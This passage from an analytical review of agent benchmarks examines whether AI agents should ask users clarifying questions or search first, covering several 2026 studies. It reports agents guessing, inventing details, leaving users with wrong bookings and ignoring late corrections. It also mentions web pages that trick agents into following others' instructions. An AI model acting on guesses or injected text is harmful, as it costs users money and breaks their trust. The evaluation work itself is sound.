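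With non-expert users on ToolSandbox, mistral-nemo leads in AUC and also leads in pass@8, by three tasks out of 37. On the airline tasks, also with non-expert users, GPT-5 completed 19 of 21 at least once, while mistral-nemo completed eight.

The order of asking and acting may explain this pattern. An expert user supplies more facts unprompted, so GPT-5 would have less to ask and would lose fewer turns, which fits its lead with experts on ToolSandbox. Airline tasks have more rules and more ways to go wrong, so an agent that acted before it had the facts would do badly there with a vague user.

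The gaps between models in the airline results can't be credited to whether they asked or acted first, because the models' general ability explains the results at least as well. Mistral-nemo is a small model from 2024, and small models may lose track of a long conversation with someone who reveals one detail at a time. It also made less progress than GPT-5 on average in every setting, including the one where it led in AUC. Chong and colleagues don't report how often each model asked before its first tool call, so the only evidence that mistral-nemo usually acts first is a single dialogue.

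Like pass@k, the AUC and PPT averages favour agents that guess, because these averages use the best of the 8 or 20 attempts at each task. For example, an agent might book one of three suitable flights at random in its first turn. If only one flight is right and booking it is the only subgoal, the agent will book it at least once in eight attempts on about 96% of tasks, and its best AUC and PPT on those tasks will be 1. An agent that always asks first and books the right flight in turn 2 would have a best AUC of 0.93 and a best PPT of 0.5. The guessing agent therefore ranks higher on both averages, although it books the wrong flight in about two-thirds of its attempts.

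Average progress over all attempts avoids this problem but doesn't measure speed. The average AUC over all attempts would be better for comparing the strategies, but the paper doesn't report it.

### The effect of the simulated user

Comparing one agent's results with expert and non-expert users at least keeps the model and the goal fixed. On the full set of airline tasks, GPT-4.1 got about as far with vague, non-expert users as with experts (best progress of 0.96 and 0.94), but it took longer. AUC fell from 0.85 with experts to 0.68 with non-experts, and PPT fell from 0.44 to 0.25, the score an agent gets for finishing in four turns.

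All six models had a lower AUC with the non-expert user on both the airline and the ToolSandbox tasks. This is evidence about how incomplete requests affect scores, but it doesn't show whether GPT-4.1 should have asked or searched to fill the gaps. If an agent needs more turns to obtain a fact, its score falls under either strategy.

Agents occasionally did worse when they received all the details at once. Chong and colleagues found airline conversations in which the expert gave all the details in the first message and the agent started making things up. The agent did better when the non-expert spread the same details over several turns. The effect on the averages was small (GPT-5's best progress was 0.96 with experts and 0.97 with non-experts), but it runs against the usual finding that models do worse when information comes in pieces.

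AUC also depends heavily on which model plays the user. When GPT-5 replaced GPT-4.1 as the non-expert user, the GPT-4.1 agent's airline AUC rose from 0.68 to 0.83. It was 0.66 with GPT-4o as the user and 0.65 with GPT-4o mini. Chong and colleagues think a stronger model behaves more like an expert even when told to play a novice. The 0.15 rise is larger than the 0.09 gap between GPT-5 and GPT-4.1 as agents when GPT-4.1 played the non-expert user. Ranking agents by AUC therefore means little unless the same model played the user for all of them.

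People checked 32 of the conversations and found that the simulated user omitted or broke an instruction in one of the 16 expert conversations and two of the 16 non-expert ones. They found no nonsensical replies and no cases in which the user took on the agent's role. That is a good result, but 16 conversations per user type are too few to estimate the error rate precisely, and GPT-4.1 played both the user and the agent in all of them.

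### How reliable is the judge?

Human raters also graded subgoals from 9 or 10 conversations for each of four agents on each benchmark. Cohen's kappa, the usual measure of agreement, corrects for chance and equals 1 when agreement is perfect.

| Agent | Airline | ToolSandbox |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.84 | 0.92 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.71 | 0.60 |
| GPT-4o | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.93 | 0.94 |

Most of these agreement rates are high, though Chong and colleagues raised them by counting every subgoal that a rater marked as ambiguous as an agreement. Agreement was lowest for GPT-4.1, where the same model was agent, user and judge, but this could be chance because each of those two checks covered only 37 to 40 subgoals. Chong and colleagues don't report a check for either Mistral model, so the human grading covers only the GPT-5 side of the comparison between mistral-nemo and GPT-5.

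In the reminder task, the subgoals required mistral-nemo to call the search tool. It did, and the judge appears to have correctly marked the subgoals as achieved. A human rater using the same subgoals would also have given credit for the empty search, so the judge's accuracy wasn't the problem.

### Telling the agent to ask when unsure

TED also includes an experiment that changes one model's instructions. A tool collects the subgoals that agents failed to meet and groups the errors by type. A person then edits these into advice, which Chong and colleagues call Human Notes, and adds it to the agent's instructions. Their example tells the agent to double-check all the requirements before changing a flight and includes the line "If you are unsure or confused, always ask clarifying questions to the user."

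Chong and colleagues tested the notes on ToolSandbox and on five airline tasks chosen for their low scores. The table gives the results from their conference slides for non-expert users, without and then with the notes.

| Agent and tasks | Average progress | AUC | PPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, ToolSandbox | 0.87 → 0.97 | 0.92 → 0.95 | 0.73 → 0.83 |
| GPT-4o mini, ToolSandbox | 0.85 → 0.91 | 0.90 → 0.92 | 0.77 → 0.74 |
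| GPT-4.1, five airline tasks | 0.38 → 0.41 | 0.47 → 0.55 | 0.12 → 0.14 |
| GPT-4o mini, five airline tasks | 0.32 → 0.33 | 0.41 → 0.45 | 0.12 → 0.14 |

GPT-4.1 improved on all three measures. GPT-4o mini made more progress on ToolSandbox but took more turns, as one would expect if it had started asking more questions. With expert users, the changes were mostly smaller. GPT-4o mini's average progress on ToolSandbox fell from 0.91 to 0.88, and its AUC on the airline tasks fell by 0.01.

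AUC and PPT mostly rose, so if the notes led to more opening questions, those questions must usually have saved at least as many turns as they used. But Chong and colleagues don't count the questions, and the gains could come from other advice in the notes, such as checking the rules before calling a tool. Their example is about flights, so the notes for the phone tasks may have put less emphasis on asking. Since the notes came from the agents' own failures on these benchmarks, some of the gain may come from advice tailored to them.

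The editing seems to have mattered. When the researchers inserted the raw list of errors instead, GPT-4o mini's PPT on ToolSandbox with non-experts fell from 0.77 to 0.66, and GPT-4.1's AUC on the five airline tasks fell from 0.47 to 0.41. Extra instructions can therefore make an agent slower, so a fair test of asking first would need to change only the instruction about questions.

### Which score suits which task

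AUC makes sense when partial results are useful in themselves or make the rest of the job easier. Chong and colleagues give the example of web browsing, where finding relevant results early narrows the search. Comparing flights is similar, since a list of fares helps the traveller decide even if the agent hasn't booked anything. But the subgoals need to describe results, such as finding the right reminder, because otherwise an agent can get most of the credit for calling the right tools without learning anything from them.

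PPT suits jobs whose parts can be done in any order, such as booking a flight and a hotel, when the user mainly wants to finish in few turns. The comparison is meaningful only if the agents reach the same final progress. On a one-turn job, asking a question halves the score of an agent that would have guessed right, even if the question guards against a serious mistake.

Neither score is much use for a non-refundable purchase. The traveller would happily take another turn to avoid the wrong ticket, so the useful measure is how often the agent gets it right. Chong and colleagues also ran the original τ²-Bench scoring on their 21 airline tasks. GPT-4.1 solved 76% of them at least once in 20 attempts, but only 10% in all 20. The second figure is more important if each mistake costs money.

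### User effort, wrong actions and undone work

AUC and PPT count a turn the same whether the user types "yes" or spends ten minutes looking for an account number. *ClarEval* tests coding agents on vague requests, and one of its scores is the average turn at which the agent settles each missing fact. This favours early clarification, whereas AUC favours early tool calls. The two agents in the flight example would still tie on the *ClarEval* score, because both ask by the end of turn 1 and get the answer in turn 2, whether or not they search first.

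Counting questions separately is a little better. *EA-Bench* (2026) records tool calls, messages to the user and the number of facts requested, because one message can ask for several facts. But even the number of questions is only a rough guide to how tiring a conversation is. In *Ask Less, Ask Better* (2026), people compared pairs of conversations with different numbers of questions. Excluding ties, they judged the questions more burdensome in the conversation with more questions 90.8% of the time, but found that conversation more tiring overall only 62.5% of the time.

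The value of the questions predicted which conversations people found more tiring better than the questions' length did. When two conversations had the same number of questions, a score based on value matched people's judgment of which was more tiring 73.6% of the time. A score based on length matched it 56.7% of the time, which is close to chance. Judged by value, GPT-5's request for an identifier it didn't need was worse than its question about which reminders to look for, but AUC and PPT don't distinguish between the two.

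*RideWay* (2026) handles the trade-off between searching and asking more directly. A failed task scores zero. A successful one starts at 1 and loses a fixed proportion for each tool call and each message to the user beyond what the task needs:

U = success × λ(tool)^(extra tool calls) × λ(turn)^(extra turns).

If both λs were 0.9, an agent that made one extra search and asked one extra question would score 0.81. Asking a necessary question does not lower the score if the reference figure for the task already allows for it. The developer can set λ(turn) lower than λ(tool) for a busy user, which would encourage the agent to search more and ask less. AUC and PPT ignore the number of tool calls within a turn, so an agent can make 40 searches before replying without lowering either score.

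The scores also don't penalize wrong actions, which is a bigger omission. Chong and colleagues left out ToolSandbox's "minefields", the events that must not happen. Suppose the agent describes both flights to the traveller but has already bought the $140 evening ticket. She complains, and in turn 2 it buys the morning one, leaving her with two tickets. Its progress is 0.67 and then 1, which gives an AUC of 0.98 and a PPT of 0.50, the same as for the agent that asked before buying.

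In a milder case from the conference slides, a user asks for a flight from New York to Singapore but forgets to say that price matters. The agent presented as poor proposes a $6,000 flight and the user agrees, but the booking needs a manager's approval because the fare is over $5,000. The agent that Chong and colleagues present as good asks whether the user wants the cheapest option. It says that suitable flights are available, so it had presumably searched already and may well have acted before asking. TED would register the needless approval only if someone had written a subgoal about it.

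Checking the final state of the database catches some of these mistakes. In *EgoBench* (2026), the database at the end of a task has to match the one the correct actions would produce, so a leftover evening ticket would fail the task. TED's judge receives only the conversation and the tool calls, so it can also miss a booking that appeared to go through but never reached the database.

By design, TED doesn't deduct progress when an agent undoes its earlier work. SAP's *agent_inspect.metrics.scorer package*, the documentation for the scoring code, states that the judge doesn't re-examine a subgoal once the agent has achieved it, and that achieved subgoals are assumed to stay achieved. This suits some tasks, such as one from ToolSandbox in which the user has the agent relabel two friends as enemies and then change them back, so the second half of a correct run reverses the first. But if an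 agent books the morning flight and later cancels it by mistake, it keeps full progress. A check of the database at the end would catch the missing booking, though it could miss that an agent had made, cancelled and remade a booking, along with any fee the traveller paid for the change.

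## Whether the agent can find the missing information itself

Asking the user for a fact that a read-only call can supply wastes their time, but more searching can't help if only the user knows the fact. The sample airline task from τ²-Bench involves both kinds of fact, since the flight number is in the database but only the user knows the $500 limit.

Much of the disagreement between advocates of asking first and advocates of acting first comes from having different kinds of facts in mind. An agent can often look up a flight number without bothering the user, but it is unlikely to find the user's spending limit by searching. Often the agent can't tell which kind of fact is missing until it has looked. If it finds two equally good answers, it can then ask the user to choose between them.

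### Agents that search and then ask

*When Search Agents Should Ask* (Tao, Deng and colleagues, 2026) tested web-search agents on DiscoBench, a benchmark from June 2026 with 211 tasks, mostly in Chinese. Each task is a chain of look-ups in which the agent needs each answer to find the next. To leave out information the agent needs, the researchers pick a step whose answer has close alternatives and replace the detail that identifies the answer with one that also fits the alternatives.

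One task originally concerned a Pathea Games title that won a bronze prize at the GWB Indie Game Awards. The rewritten version says only that the game "won an award", which fits both My Time at Portia and My Time at Sandrock. If the agent asks which one the user means, the simulated user mentions the bronze prize, and another search identifies Sandrock. Another task depends on a list of the top three beer festivals. The clues fit Munich if the list covers the world and Harbin if it covers China. Few agents would ask which list the user meant before a search had turned up both lists.

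The tasks contain 463 of these ambiguous steps, one to three per task. In about a quarter of them, the request contains an error, such as a made-up nickname for the Netherlands, so a search finds no match.

When building DiscoBench, the researchers also ran an agent that could search but not ask the user questions, and discarded some of the tasks it solved. The benchmark therefore consists largely of cases where the user holds the missing fact, so it can't be used to measure how common such cases are.

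Nine models reached the same 146 ambiguous steps. They included Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.7 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, all released before the summer of 2026. Tao and colleagues sorted each model's behavior at each step by whether it asked a clarifying question and how much it searched. The table gives averages over the nine models.

| What the agent did | Share of cases | Steps passed |
|---|---|---|
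| Guessed after at most three searches | 31% | 56.5% |
| Guessed after more than three searches | 35% | 51.9% |
| Searched, then asked | 32% | 93.4% |
| Asked before searching | 1% | – |

The agents that guessed did about as well as if they had picked at random between two candidates.

### How much of the gap comes from asking

The models chose whether to ask, so the groups may differ in other ways. Stronger models asked more. Gemini 3.1 Pro searched and then asked at 55% of the steps, compared with 23% for Hunyuan 3.0, one of the weakest. But differences between models can't explain the whole gap in pass rates, because the gap also appears within each of the nine models. For example, Hunyuan passed 93.9% of the steps where it searched and then asked, and 51.4% of those where it guessed quickly.

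Differences between the steps are harder to rule out. A model may ask when its search has produced two clear candidates and guess when the results are messy. The 93.4% would then partly reflect searches that were already going well.

This problem is worse for the comparison between the two kinds of guessing. Tao and colleagues conclude that searching on instead of asking is a major way for agents to fail. But difficult steps take more searches, so difficulty alone could explain the 4.6-point gap. For MiniMax M2.7, the order was reversed, with 51.5% after many searches and 50.0% after few. It is safer to conclude only that the extra searches didn't help.

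A second set of runs gave a fairer test by keeping the models the same and adding a warning to the instructions that a description might fit several candidates and that the user had the facts needed to tell them apart. Across ten models, the average number of questions per task rose from 0.55 to 1.05, the share of steps passed from 50.1% to 57.6%, and the share of tasks solved from 28.6% to 33.7%.

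These gains look small next to a gap of about 40 points, but the agents asked only half a question more per task. If each question raised the chance of passing its step by 39 points, an average task would gain

0.5 × 0.39 ≈ 0.2 steps.

The three sample tasks in the paper have three or four steps each, so this would raise the share of steps passed by roughly 5 to 7 points, close to the actual 7.5. This crude estimate suggests that asking accounts for much of the gap. However, real users rarely warn an agent that their requests are ambiguous. The warning also didn't help every model finish more tasks. With the warning, Claude Opus 4.7 passed more steps but solved 38.9% of the tasks, down from 39.8%.

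Agents that could ask questions still needed to search. When the researchers removed the search tool, the share of tasks Gemini 3.1 Pro solved fell from 40.8% to 19.9%, and the share for Doubao Seed 2.0 Pro, the best performer, fell from 43.1% to 2.4%. The simulated user can give only one clue about each gap, so the agent has to do the rest of the research itself.

DiscoBench can't show whether it is better to search or ask first, because the agents asked before any search at only 14 of 1,314 steps. This is unsurprising, since their instructions were to search first.

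### Finding the record instead of asking for it

In a retail task from τ²-Bench, a customer wants to change the boots in a pending order to size 8 in the same material. The customer gives a name and ZIP code, but not the order number or an email address, which the customer has forgotten. *Asking for What Was Never Requested* (Levy, Yehudai et al., 2026) describes two agents given this request. One asks for the email address and order number sixteen times and never changes the boots. The other looks up the account by name and ZIP code, finds the order and size-8 boots in the same material, and completes the task. Both use the same model, but the researchers at IBM and the Weizmann Institute trained the second to ask better questions.

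In these tests, the trained model's "questions" are look-ups in the store's records, never questions to the customer. The agent that failed had used up its sixteen look-ups by requesting details it didn't have, when it could have searched with the ones it did. The study therefore compares good look-ups with bad ones, and doesn't test whether the agent should have looked up the information or asked the customer for it.

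The agent's questioner, Qwen3-8B, is a small model that asks one question at a time or decides to stop. Its drafter, GPT-OSS-120B, is a larger model that works with whatever the questions retrieve. Levy and colleagues train only the questioner. They take a recorded run, go back to one step, generate eight alternative questions and continue the run from each. The questioner learns to prefer the question that leads to the required evidence soonest, and to keep asking while evidence is missing. CLEAT uses a similar replay to measure how much a question helps, but there the questions go to the user.

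The questioner's training material came entirely from general-knowledge questions that take several look-ups to answer. The researchers then put the questioner into a customer-service agent with no further training and tested it on 25 retail and 17 airline tasks from τ²-Bench. Each run continued a recorded conversation from partway through. Every agent could ask at most sixteen questions and make at most sixteen tool calls, and it couldn't use fewer of one to get more of the other.

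The table compares the trained questioner with two untrained ones, with the rest of the agent unchanged. Follow-up turns are the further messages the simulated customer had to send. Each cell has two results because the researchers tried two versions of the instruction about when to stop asking.

| Compared with | Retail tasks completed | Retail follow-up turns | Airline tasks completed | Airline follow-up turns |
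|---|---|---|---|---|
| The same model, untrained | +20.3 and +20.0 points | −0.66 and −0.74 | +6.9 and +6.4 points | −0.06 and −0.44 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, untrained | +17.0 and +12.7 points | −1.60 and −1.75 | 0.0 and +3.4 points | +0.75 and −0.07 |

The retail result is strong for such a small test. Success rates rose from 13% to 34% and from 12% to 32%. Results improved on ten of the 25 tasks and got worse on none. The trained questioner also asked 1.3 to 1.4 fewer questions per conversation, and more of them led to a record the task needed. The agent still failed about two-thirds of the tasks.

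The evidence that better look-ups save the customer effort is weaker. Levy and colleagues chose follow-up turns as their main measure in advance, but the drop compared with the untrained version of the same model was too small to distinguish from chance. The drop was clear only against GPT-OSS-120B in retail. The agent also completed more tasks there, so the drop didn't come from giving up early.

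In the airline tasks, the trained questioner beat its untrained version, but possibly by as little as one point, and it did no better than GPT-OSS-120B. One of the two training runs showed no clear gain on its own. Under one version of the instructions, about half of the trained questioner's questions nearly repeated an earlier one. Airline tasks may also depend less on finding a record and more on applying the rules correctly, but the study doesn't test that explanation.

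A separate experiment used a newer model, Claude Sonnet 5, in every role, with no special training. Splitting the agent into a questioner and a drafter cut follow-up turns in retail by 4.5 compared with an agent that breaks the problem into sub-questions. Most of this reduction came from avoiding excessively long conversations. The split agent exceeded sixteen look-ups in 13 of 102 runs, while the other agent did so in 57. The airline results were again too uncertain to show a difference.

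Levy and colleagues also let one untrained questioner ask the customer questions, but only about things no document could settle. It put 8 of its 1,243 airline questions to the customer. That may have been too few, since airline customers have limits and preferences that appear in no database, but nobody tested whether asking more would have helped.

### Checking the car before asking the driver

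*CAR-bench* (Kirmayr, Stappen and André, 2026), a benchmark for in-car voice assistants, counts an unnecessary question as a failure. It simulates a car with 58 tools for functions such as navigation, windows, climate and calendars. In 50 "disambiguation" tasks, the driver's request leaves something open, and the agent has to work out whether the answer is already available or only the driver can give it.

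The agent's instructions give priority to the car's safety rules, then the driver's explicit request, then stored preferences, then default settings, then the current situation. The agent should ask the driver only if more than one valid option remains, but then it must ask rather than choose the option that seems most likely. If the driver says "close the window" and only one window is open, the agent should close that one. If the driver says "open the window" and nothing indicates how far, it has to ask.

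The agent fails if it asks the driver to choose something it could have looked up, but it may state its choice and ask for confirmation. It also fails if it guesses and puts the car in the wrong state, even if it corrects the mistake, because a window opening unexpectedly could distract the driver.

In one example, the driver said "Turn on the fan" without giving a speed. GPT-5 correctly checked the stored preferences first, but found no preferred speed. It then set the fan to level 1 when it should have asked. Asking would have been a mistake if the preferences had included a speed.

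The results compare different models on the same tasks. The models date from 2025 and early 2026.

| Model | Success on a single attempt | At least once in three | All three times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 58% | 68% | 46% |
| GPT-5.2 | 56% | 70% | 42% |
| GPT-5 | 46% | 68% | 36% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, with reasoning | 38% | 52% | 22% |
| GPT-4.1 | 34% | 46% | 22% |

Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded all three times on 80% of the benchmark's ordinary tasks, compared with 46% of the ambiguous ones. The two sets contain different tasks, so the drop isn't purely the effect of ambiguity, but it is large enough to suggest that choosing between a look-up and a question is hard. GPT-5 solved 68% of the ambiguous tasks at least once, but only about half of those reliably.

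Kirmayr and colleagues reviewed a sample of GPT-5's failures on these tasks and attributed about 90% to acting too soon. That category includes guessing and asking the driver before checking all the available information. They don't give separate figures for the two, so it isn't clear whether GPT-5 asked too much or too little. The simulated driver was also at fault in 7 of the 250 GPT-5 runs they checked.

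CAR-bench shows how often agents fail to look for missing information before asking the user, even when told to. It can't show that looking first is the better policy, because its instructions and scoring are based on the assumption that it is. That assumption is reasonable when the user is driving, but a user at a desk might prefer a quick question to a long wait.

### When to stop looking

An agent that looks first also needs a point at which to give up and ask. Let *f* be the chance that the records contain the fact at all, and *d* the chance that one search finds it if it is there. After *n* failed searches, the chance that the next one succeeds is

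d × f(1 − d)ⁿ / [f(1 − d)ⁿ + 1 − f].

Each failed search makes it less likely that the information is there to find. If the information is findable with probability *f* = 0.5, and each search finds it with probability *d* = 0.6 when it is, the chance of success is 30% for the first search, 17% for the second, 8% for the third and 4% for the fourth. Under the ask-or-act rule, a search before the non-refundable booking was worth making only if its chance of success was above about 9%, so the agent should search twice and then ask if both searches fail.

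How long the agent should search before asking depends heavily on its starting estimate that the information is there. If it is 95% sure that the database holds the flight number, it should search up to six times. If it thinks there is less than about a 15% chance that any record mentions the traveller's spending limit, it should ask straight away. These figures assume that each search is independent. In practice, a reworded search often returns the same pages, so the chance that another search will succeed falls faster and the agent should ask sooner.

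Current agents may not stop searching when they should. In Levy and colleagues' tests on general-knowledge questions, the untrained Qwen3-8B stopped at only about 15% of the points where it already had all the evidence it needed. Training raised this to 43% on one set of questions and 55% on another. A larger model may do better, but an agent that searches for longer than it needs to could easily do the same when there is no answer to find.

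### Looking first compared with the two pure strategies

When only the user can supply the missing information, agents that search first and then ask do clearly better than agents that act without asking. The best evidence is from DiscoBench, because the gap holds within every model and the experiment with different instructions supports the same conclusion. Searching and then asking also works better than asking without ever searching, though few people would defend that strategy for a task that needs research.

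The most important comparison is between an agent that searches before asking and one that asks before searching, but there is little evidence on it. In Edwards and Schuster's coding experiment, an agent that had to ask before running anything solved about as many problems as one whose questions were spread over the run. This suggests that searching first may do little to raise the success rate. It is more likely to reduce the number of questions and improve their quality. In *Ambig-SWE*, the models that explored the code first needed fewer questions than one that asked immediately, though other differences between the models could explain that.

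Searching first should also lead to better questions. The agent can skip questions the search has already answered and offer real options, as with the two flights to Philadelphia. A search can also reveal a gap that isn't apparent from the request, as with the beer festivals.

The agent should still ask some questions before acting. If a user asks for a holiday without naming a destination or month, almost any search is too broad to be useful. A stored preference can also be wrong for the current trip. A traveller who has always booked the cheapest fare may have a meeting to get to this time, so the agent should tell her which preference it used.

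### When a look-up is slow, expensive or risky

Look-ups can be slow, which weakens the main argument for looking first, that it is supposed to take almost no time. On CAR-bench's ordinary tasks, GPT-5 averaged 22.7 seconds per model call, Claude Sonnet 4 took 5.3 seconds and Gemini 2.5 Flash took 1.1. If GPT-5 needs two calls in a row to find out which window a driver means, the driver waits about 45 seconds for something that takes two seconds to say. Newer models and different servers will give different times, but each step adds to the delay.

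Cost was less of an obstacle. A whole task cost $0.11 with GPT-5, $0.26 with Claude Sonnet 4 and $0.02 with Gemini 2.5 Flash. Most of that went on rereading the model's instructions and tool descriptions at each call, so extra look-ups add to the bill even when they return very little, which would be noticeable for a company that handles millions of requests.

The greater the loss from a look-up, the more likely it must be to succeed to be worth trying before asking. For the non-refundable booking, where asking has an expected loss of 2.2, a look-up with a loss of 1.1 instead of 0.2 needs a 50% chance of success. A look-up with a loss above 2.2 is never worth trying first.

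These benchmarks don't measure risk, which is harder to quantify. CAR-bench lets the agent make any number of extra look-ups without lowering its score, and DiscoBench's searches are of public web pages. But a read-only call can still do harm. An agent could find out which colleagues "the team" refers to by reading the user's private messages, but she may mind that much more than a short question. Some credit checks leave a mark on a person's file even though the agent only reads it. A web page can also contain text written to trick an agent into following someone else's instructions.

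In such cases the agent should ask before it looks, even if it is sure the answer is there. It can ask for the missing fact or for permission to search, and the user may well find it easier to name the three colleagues than to decide whether to let an agent read her messages.

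## How the value of an answer changes as the task goes on

An agent that looks for information before asking the user a question gets its answer later than one that asks at once. How much this matters depends on how fast the answer loses its value. If the traveller mentions her noon deadline while the agent is still comparing fares, the agent only has to drop the evening flight from its list. If she mentions it after the agent has booked a flight, a car and a hotel, the agent has to redo most of its work.

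Gulati and colleagues, at the consultancy PwC, measured how answers lose value in May 2026 by giving agents the same fact at different points in a task. On one benchmark, an answer about the goal was worth almost as much after the first action as at the start, but it lost most of that value by 30% of the way through the task. Their results mostly contradict their claim that an answer after the midpoint is worse than no answer.

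### Setting the clock

The experiment uses 84 of the incomplete requests that Pu and colleagues built: 36 from MCP-Atlas, 30 from TheAgentCompany and 18 from SWE-Bench Pro. Each model first did the complete version of a task three times, and its average number of actions became the expected length *B*. An action is one tool call or one message from the agent. The missing fact then arrived in a message such as "By the way, please give me the result in CSV format", after action

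max(1, ⌊B × t⌋),

where *t* is 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 or 0.9 and the brackets mean rounding down. In two further conditions, the agent had the full request from the start or never got the fact at all. With three runs per condition, this took 6,048 runs.

Because of rounding, different percentages can refer to the same point in a task. MCP-Atlas tasks had expected lengths of 6 to 20 actions, so "10%" means after the first action on any task shorter than 20 actions. On a six-action task, "30%" also means after the first action. Some coding tasks had an expected length of one action, so all five messages arrived at the same point.

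### The commitment model

Gulati and colleagues expected different facts to lose value at different speeds. They put a ceiling on the value of an answer after *t* actions:

V(t) ≤ V(0) × (1 − C(t)).

*V*(0) is the value of having the fact from the start, and *C*(*t*), the commitment, is the share of the agent's actions so far that depended on that fact. If knowing the noon deadline from the start would raise the chance of success by 40 points, and half the actions so far depended on the deadline, learning it now can raise the chance by at most 20 points.

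The goal and background shape nearly everything the agent does, so answers that supply them were predicted to lose value early. A missing input affects only the steps that use it, and the agent may find it by exploring, so an answer that supplies it should lose value gradually. A constraint learned late can conflict with finished work, and repairing that work may take more effort than the constraint is worth.

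Taken literally, the formula implies that if every action depends on the goal, *C* is already 1 after the first action and the answer is worthless, which is the opposite of what the experiment found. The formula works better if *C* is the share of the whole task's work. It also assumes that the agent can't undo anything, which is true of buying a non-refundable ticket but not of running a search. Nobody measured *C* directly, so the experiment tests the formula's predictions but not the formula itself.

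### Results on MCP-Atlas

With three runs per condition, pass@3 is just the share of task–model pairs with at least one success.

| Answer arrives at | Missing goal (18 pairs) | Missing input (28 pairs) | Missing constraint (23 pairs) | Missing context (5 pairs) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start (full request) | 0.80 | 0.57 | 0.12 | 0.80 |
| 10% | 0.78 | 0.46 | 0.17 | 0.80 |
| 30% | 0.50 | 0.36 | 0.13 | 0.60 |
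| 50% | 0.44 | 0.36 | 0.13 | 0.60 |
| 70% | 0.39 | 0.32 | 0.13 | 0.40 |
| 90% | 0.39 | 0.25 | 0.13 | 0.60 |
| Never (no answer) | 0.40 | 0.33 | 0.12 | 0.60 |

Having the goal from the start was worth 0.40. An answer that came 10% of the way through the task was worth 0.38, or 95% as much. The value fell to a quarter of the original at 30%, a tenth at 50%, and nothing by 70%. In one task, the user wanted data in a format suitable for a spreadsheet, and agents without further guidance produced JSON, a format for programs. When agents were told at 10% that the user wanted CSV, they produced it. When they were told at 50%, two of the three models had to discard three to five actions, and by 90% all three had already finished in the wrong format.

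The drop from 0.78 to 0.50 is large, but it comes from five pairs out of 18.

The table doesn't really support Gulati and colleagues' conclusion that answers about inputs keep their value until about halfway. The full request was worth 0.24 on this benchmark, and an answer at 10% kept a little over half of that. An answer at 30% or 50% was worth 0.03, which is about one pair out of 28. By 30%, the input answers had lost at least as large a share of their value as the goal answers, so the benchmark doesn't show the predicted contrast, in which goal answers lose value quickly and input answers lose it slowly.

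The constraint and context columns provide little evidence about how an answer's value changes. On the constraint tasks, agents did no better with the full request than with the fact missing, so an answer had no measured value that could decline. The context column has only five pairs, so a single pair moves the score by 0.20.

### Are late answers worse than none?

Gulati and colleagues write in their abstract that delaying any kind of clarification past the midpoint leaves the agent worse off than never asking. On SWE-Bench Pro, however, clarification after the midpoint left the agent better off than never asking.

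| Answer arrives at | Missing goal (21 pairs) | Missing input (24 pairs) | Missing constraint (31 pairs) | Missing context (12 pairs) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start (full request) | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0.81 | 0.67 |
| 10% | 0.86 | 1.00 | 0.81 | 0.92 |
| 30% | 0.81 | 0.92 | 0.74 | 0.92 |
| 50% | 0.67 | 0.79 | 0.74 | 0.67 |
| 70% | 0.81 | 0.79 | 0.74 | 0.92 |
| 90% | 0.71 | 0.75 | 0.68 | 0.92 |
| Never (no answer) | 0.46 | 0.63 | 0.56 | 0.75 |

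Of the 22 results across the three benchmarks for answers given at 70% or 90% of the way through the task, twelve are higher than the score without an answer, four are equal and six are lower. Four of the six drops are between 0.01 and 0.04, and the largest comes from one context pair on MCP-Atlas. When the benchmarks are weighted by their published numbers of pairs, supplying the goal at 90% gives a score of about 0.29, compared with 0.24 for no answer. Supplying inputs at 90% gives about 0.35, compared with 0.33 for no answer.

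The statistical test could confirm a benefit but not harm. It found a significant gain only from answers that supplied missing goals or constraints on outcome-critical tasks, and only up to 30% of the way through the task. The paper's abstract challenges the intuition that earlier is always better, but the body states that it is.

The SWE-Bench Pro results aren't a clear rebuttal either. On tasks with an expected length of one action, the "90%" answer came early, which flattens the curve by an unknown amount. Several scores are higher than with the full request, probably because of noise, though a fact may also stand out more in its own message than inside a long description.

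TheAgentCompany adds almost no evidence, because even with the full request agents solved only 20% of the goal tasks, 29% of the input tasks and none of the constraint tasks. The paper also lists 130 task-model pairs for this benchmark, more than the 90 that 30 tasks and three models allow, and 88 for SWE-Bench Pro, where the maximum is 54. Counting a task twice when it lacks two kinds of information would explain most of the excess, but Gulati and colleagues state that they count each pair once. The cells are therefore probably smaller than reported.

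### A second timing test

*When Users Change Their Mind* (Zou, Miao and colleagues, 2026) had already reported a similar experiment on 165 web tasks. An agent worked on an incomplete request from start to finish. The researchers then replayed its run up to a chosen point, added the missing detail and let the agent continue. The table gives the share of tasks completed.

| Model | 20% | 40% | 60% | 80% | No answer |
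|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 47.3% | 55.8% | 54.6% | 57.0% | 13.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 47.3% | 44.2% | 41.2% | 42.4% | 13.3% |

Late answers were far better than none, and Opus did best with the latest ones. This is stronger evidence than PwC's late results because each row covers the same 165 tasks. The percentages are also defined slightly differently from PwC's, as shares of the agent's own run on the incomplete request, so the message always arrived before the agent had finished. PwC used shares of the length of a run with full information, so an agent could finish before a 90% message was due.

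The web agents also had enough steps to recover. They could make up to 30 model calls, and success levelled off about ten actions after the new detail arrived. They sometimes failed because they acknowledged the message without changing what they had already done. In one task, the user asked for walking and driving times to a university and later named a different starting point. The failing agent acknowledged the change but left the old starting point in the map's search form.

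Zou and colleagues also conclude that late information reduces the performance of smaller models more. That may be true, but their table has identical figures for Claude Haiku 4.5 and DeepSeek V3.1 at 40%, 60% and 80%, so at least one of those two rows must be wrong.

### What the agent has done by then

The share of actions completed may be a poor measure of commitment. In *PAUSE*, Patel, Tan and colleagues (2026) looked for the first change to the project's source code in 500 runs by Qwen3-coder on SWE-bench Verified. In the 476 runs that contained one, it came at a median of 60% of the way through, and after the midpoint in four out of five. Before that, the agent mostly read files, ran commands and reproduced the bug.

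An answer halfway through such a run overturns very little of the agent's work, which could explain why late answers still helped on SWE-Bench Pro, although the models and tasks were different. Patel and colleagues also found that advice worked best just before that first edit. Earlier, there was too little evidence to build a plan on, and later the agent had to undo its own changes. But their advice came from a second model that had read the agent's work, not from a user with a fact the agent lacked. A fact such as a deadline is just as accurate when the user gives it early.

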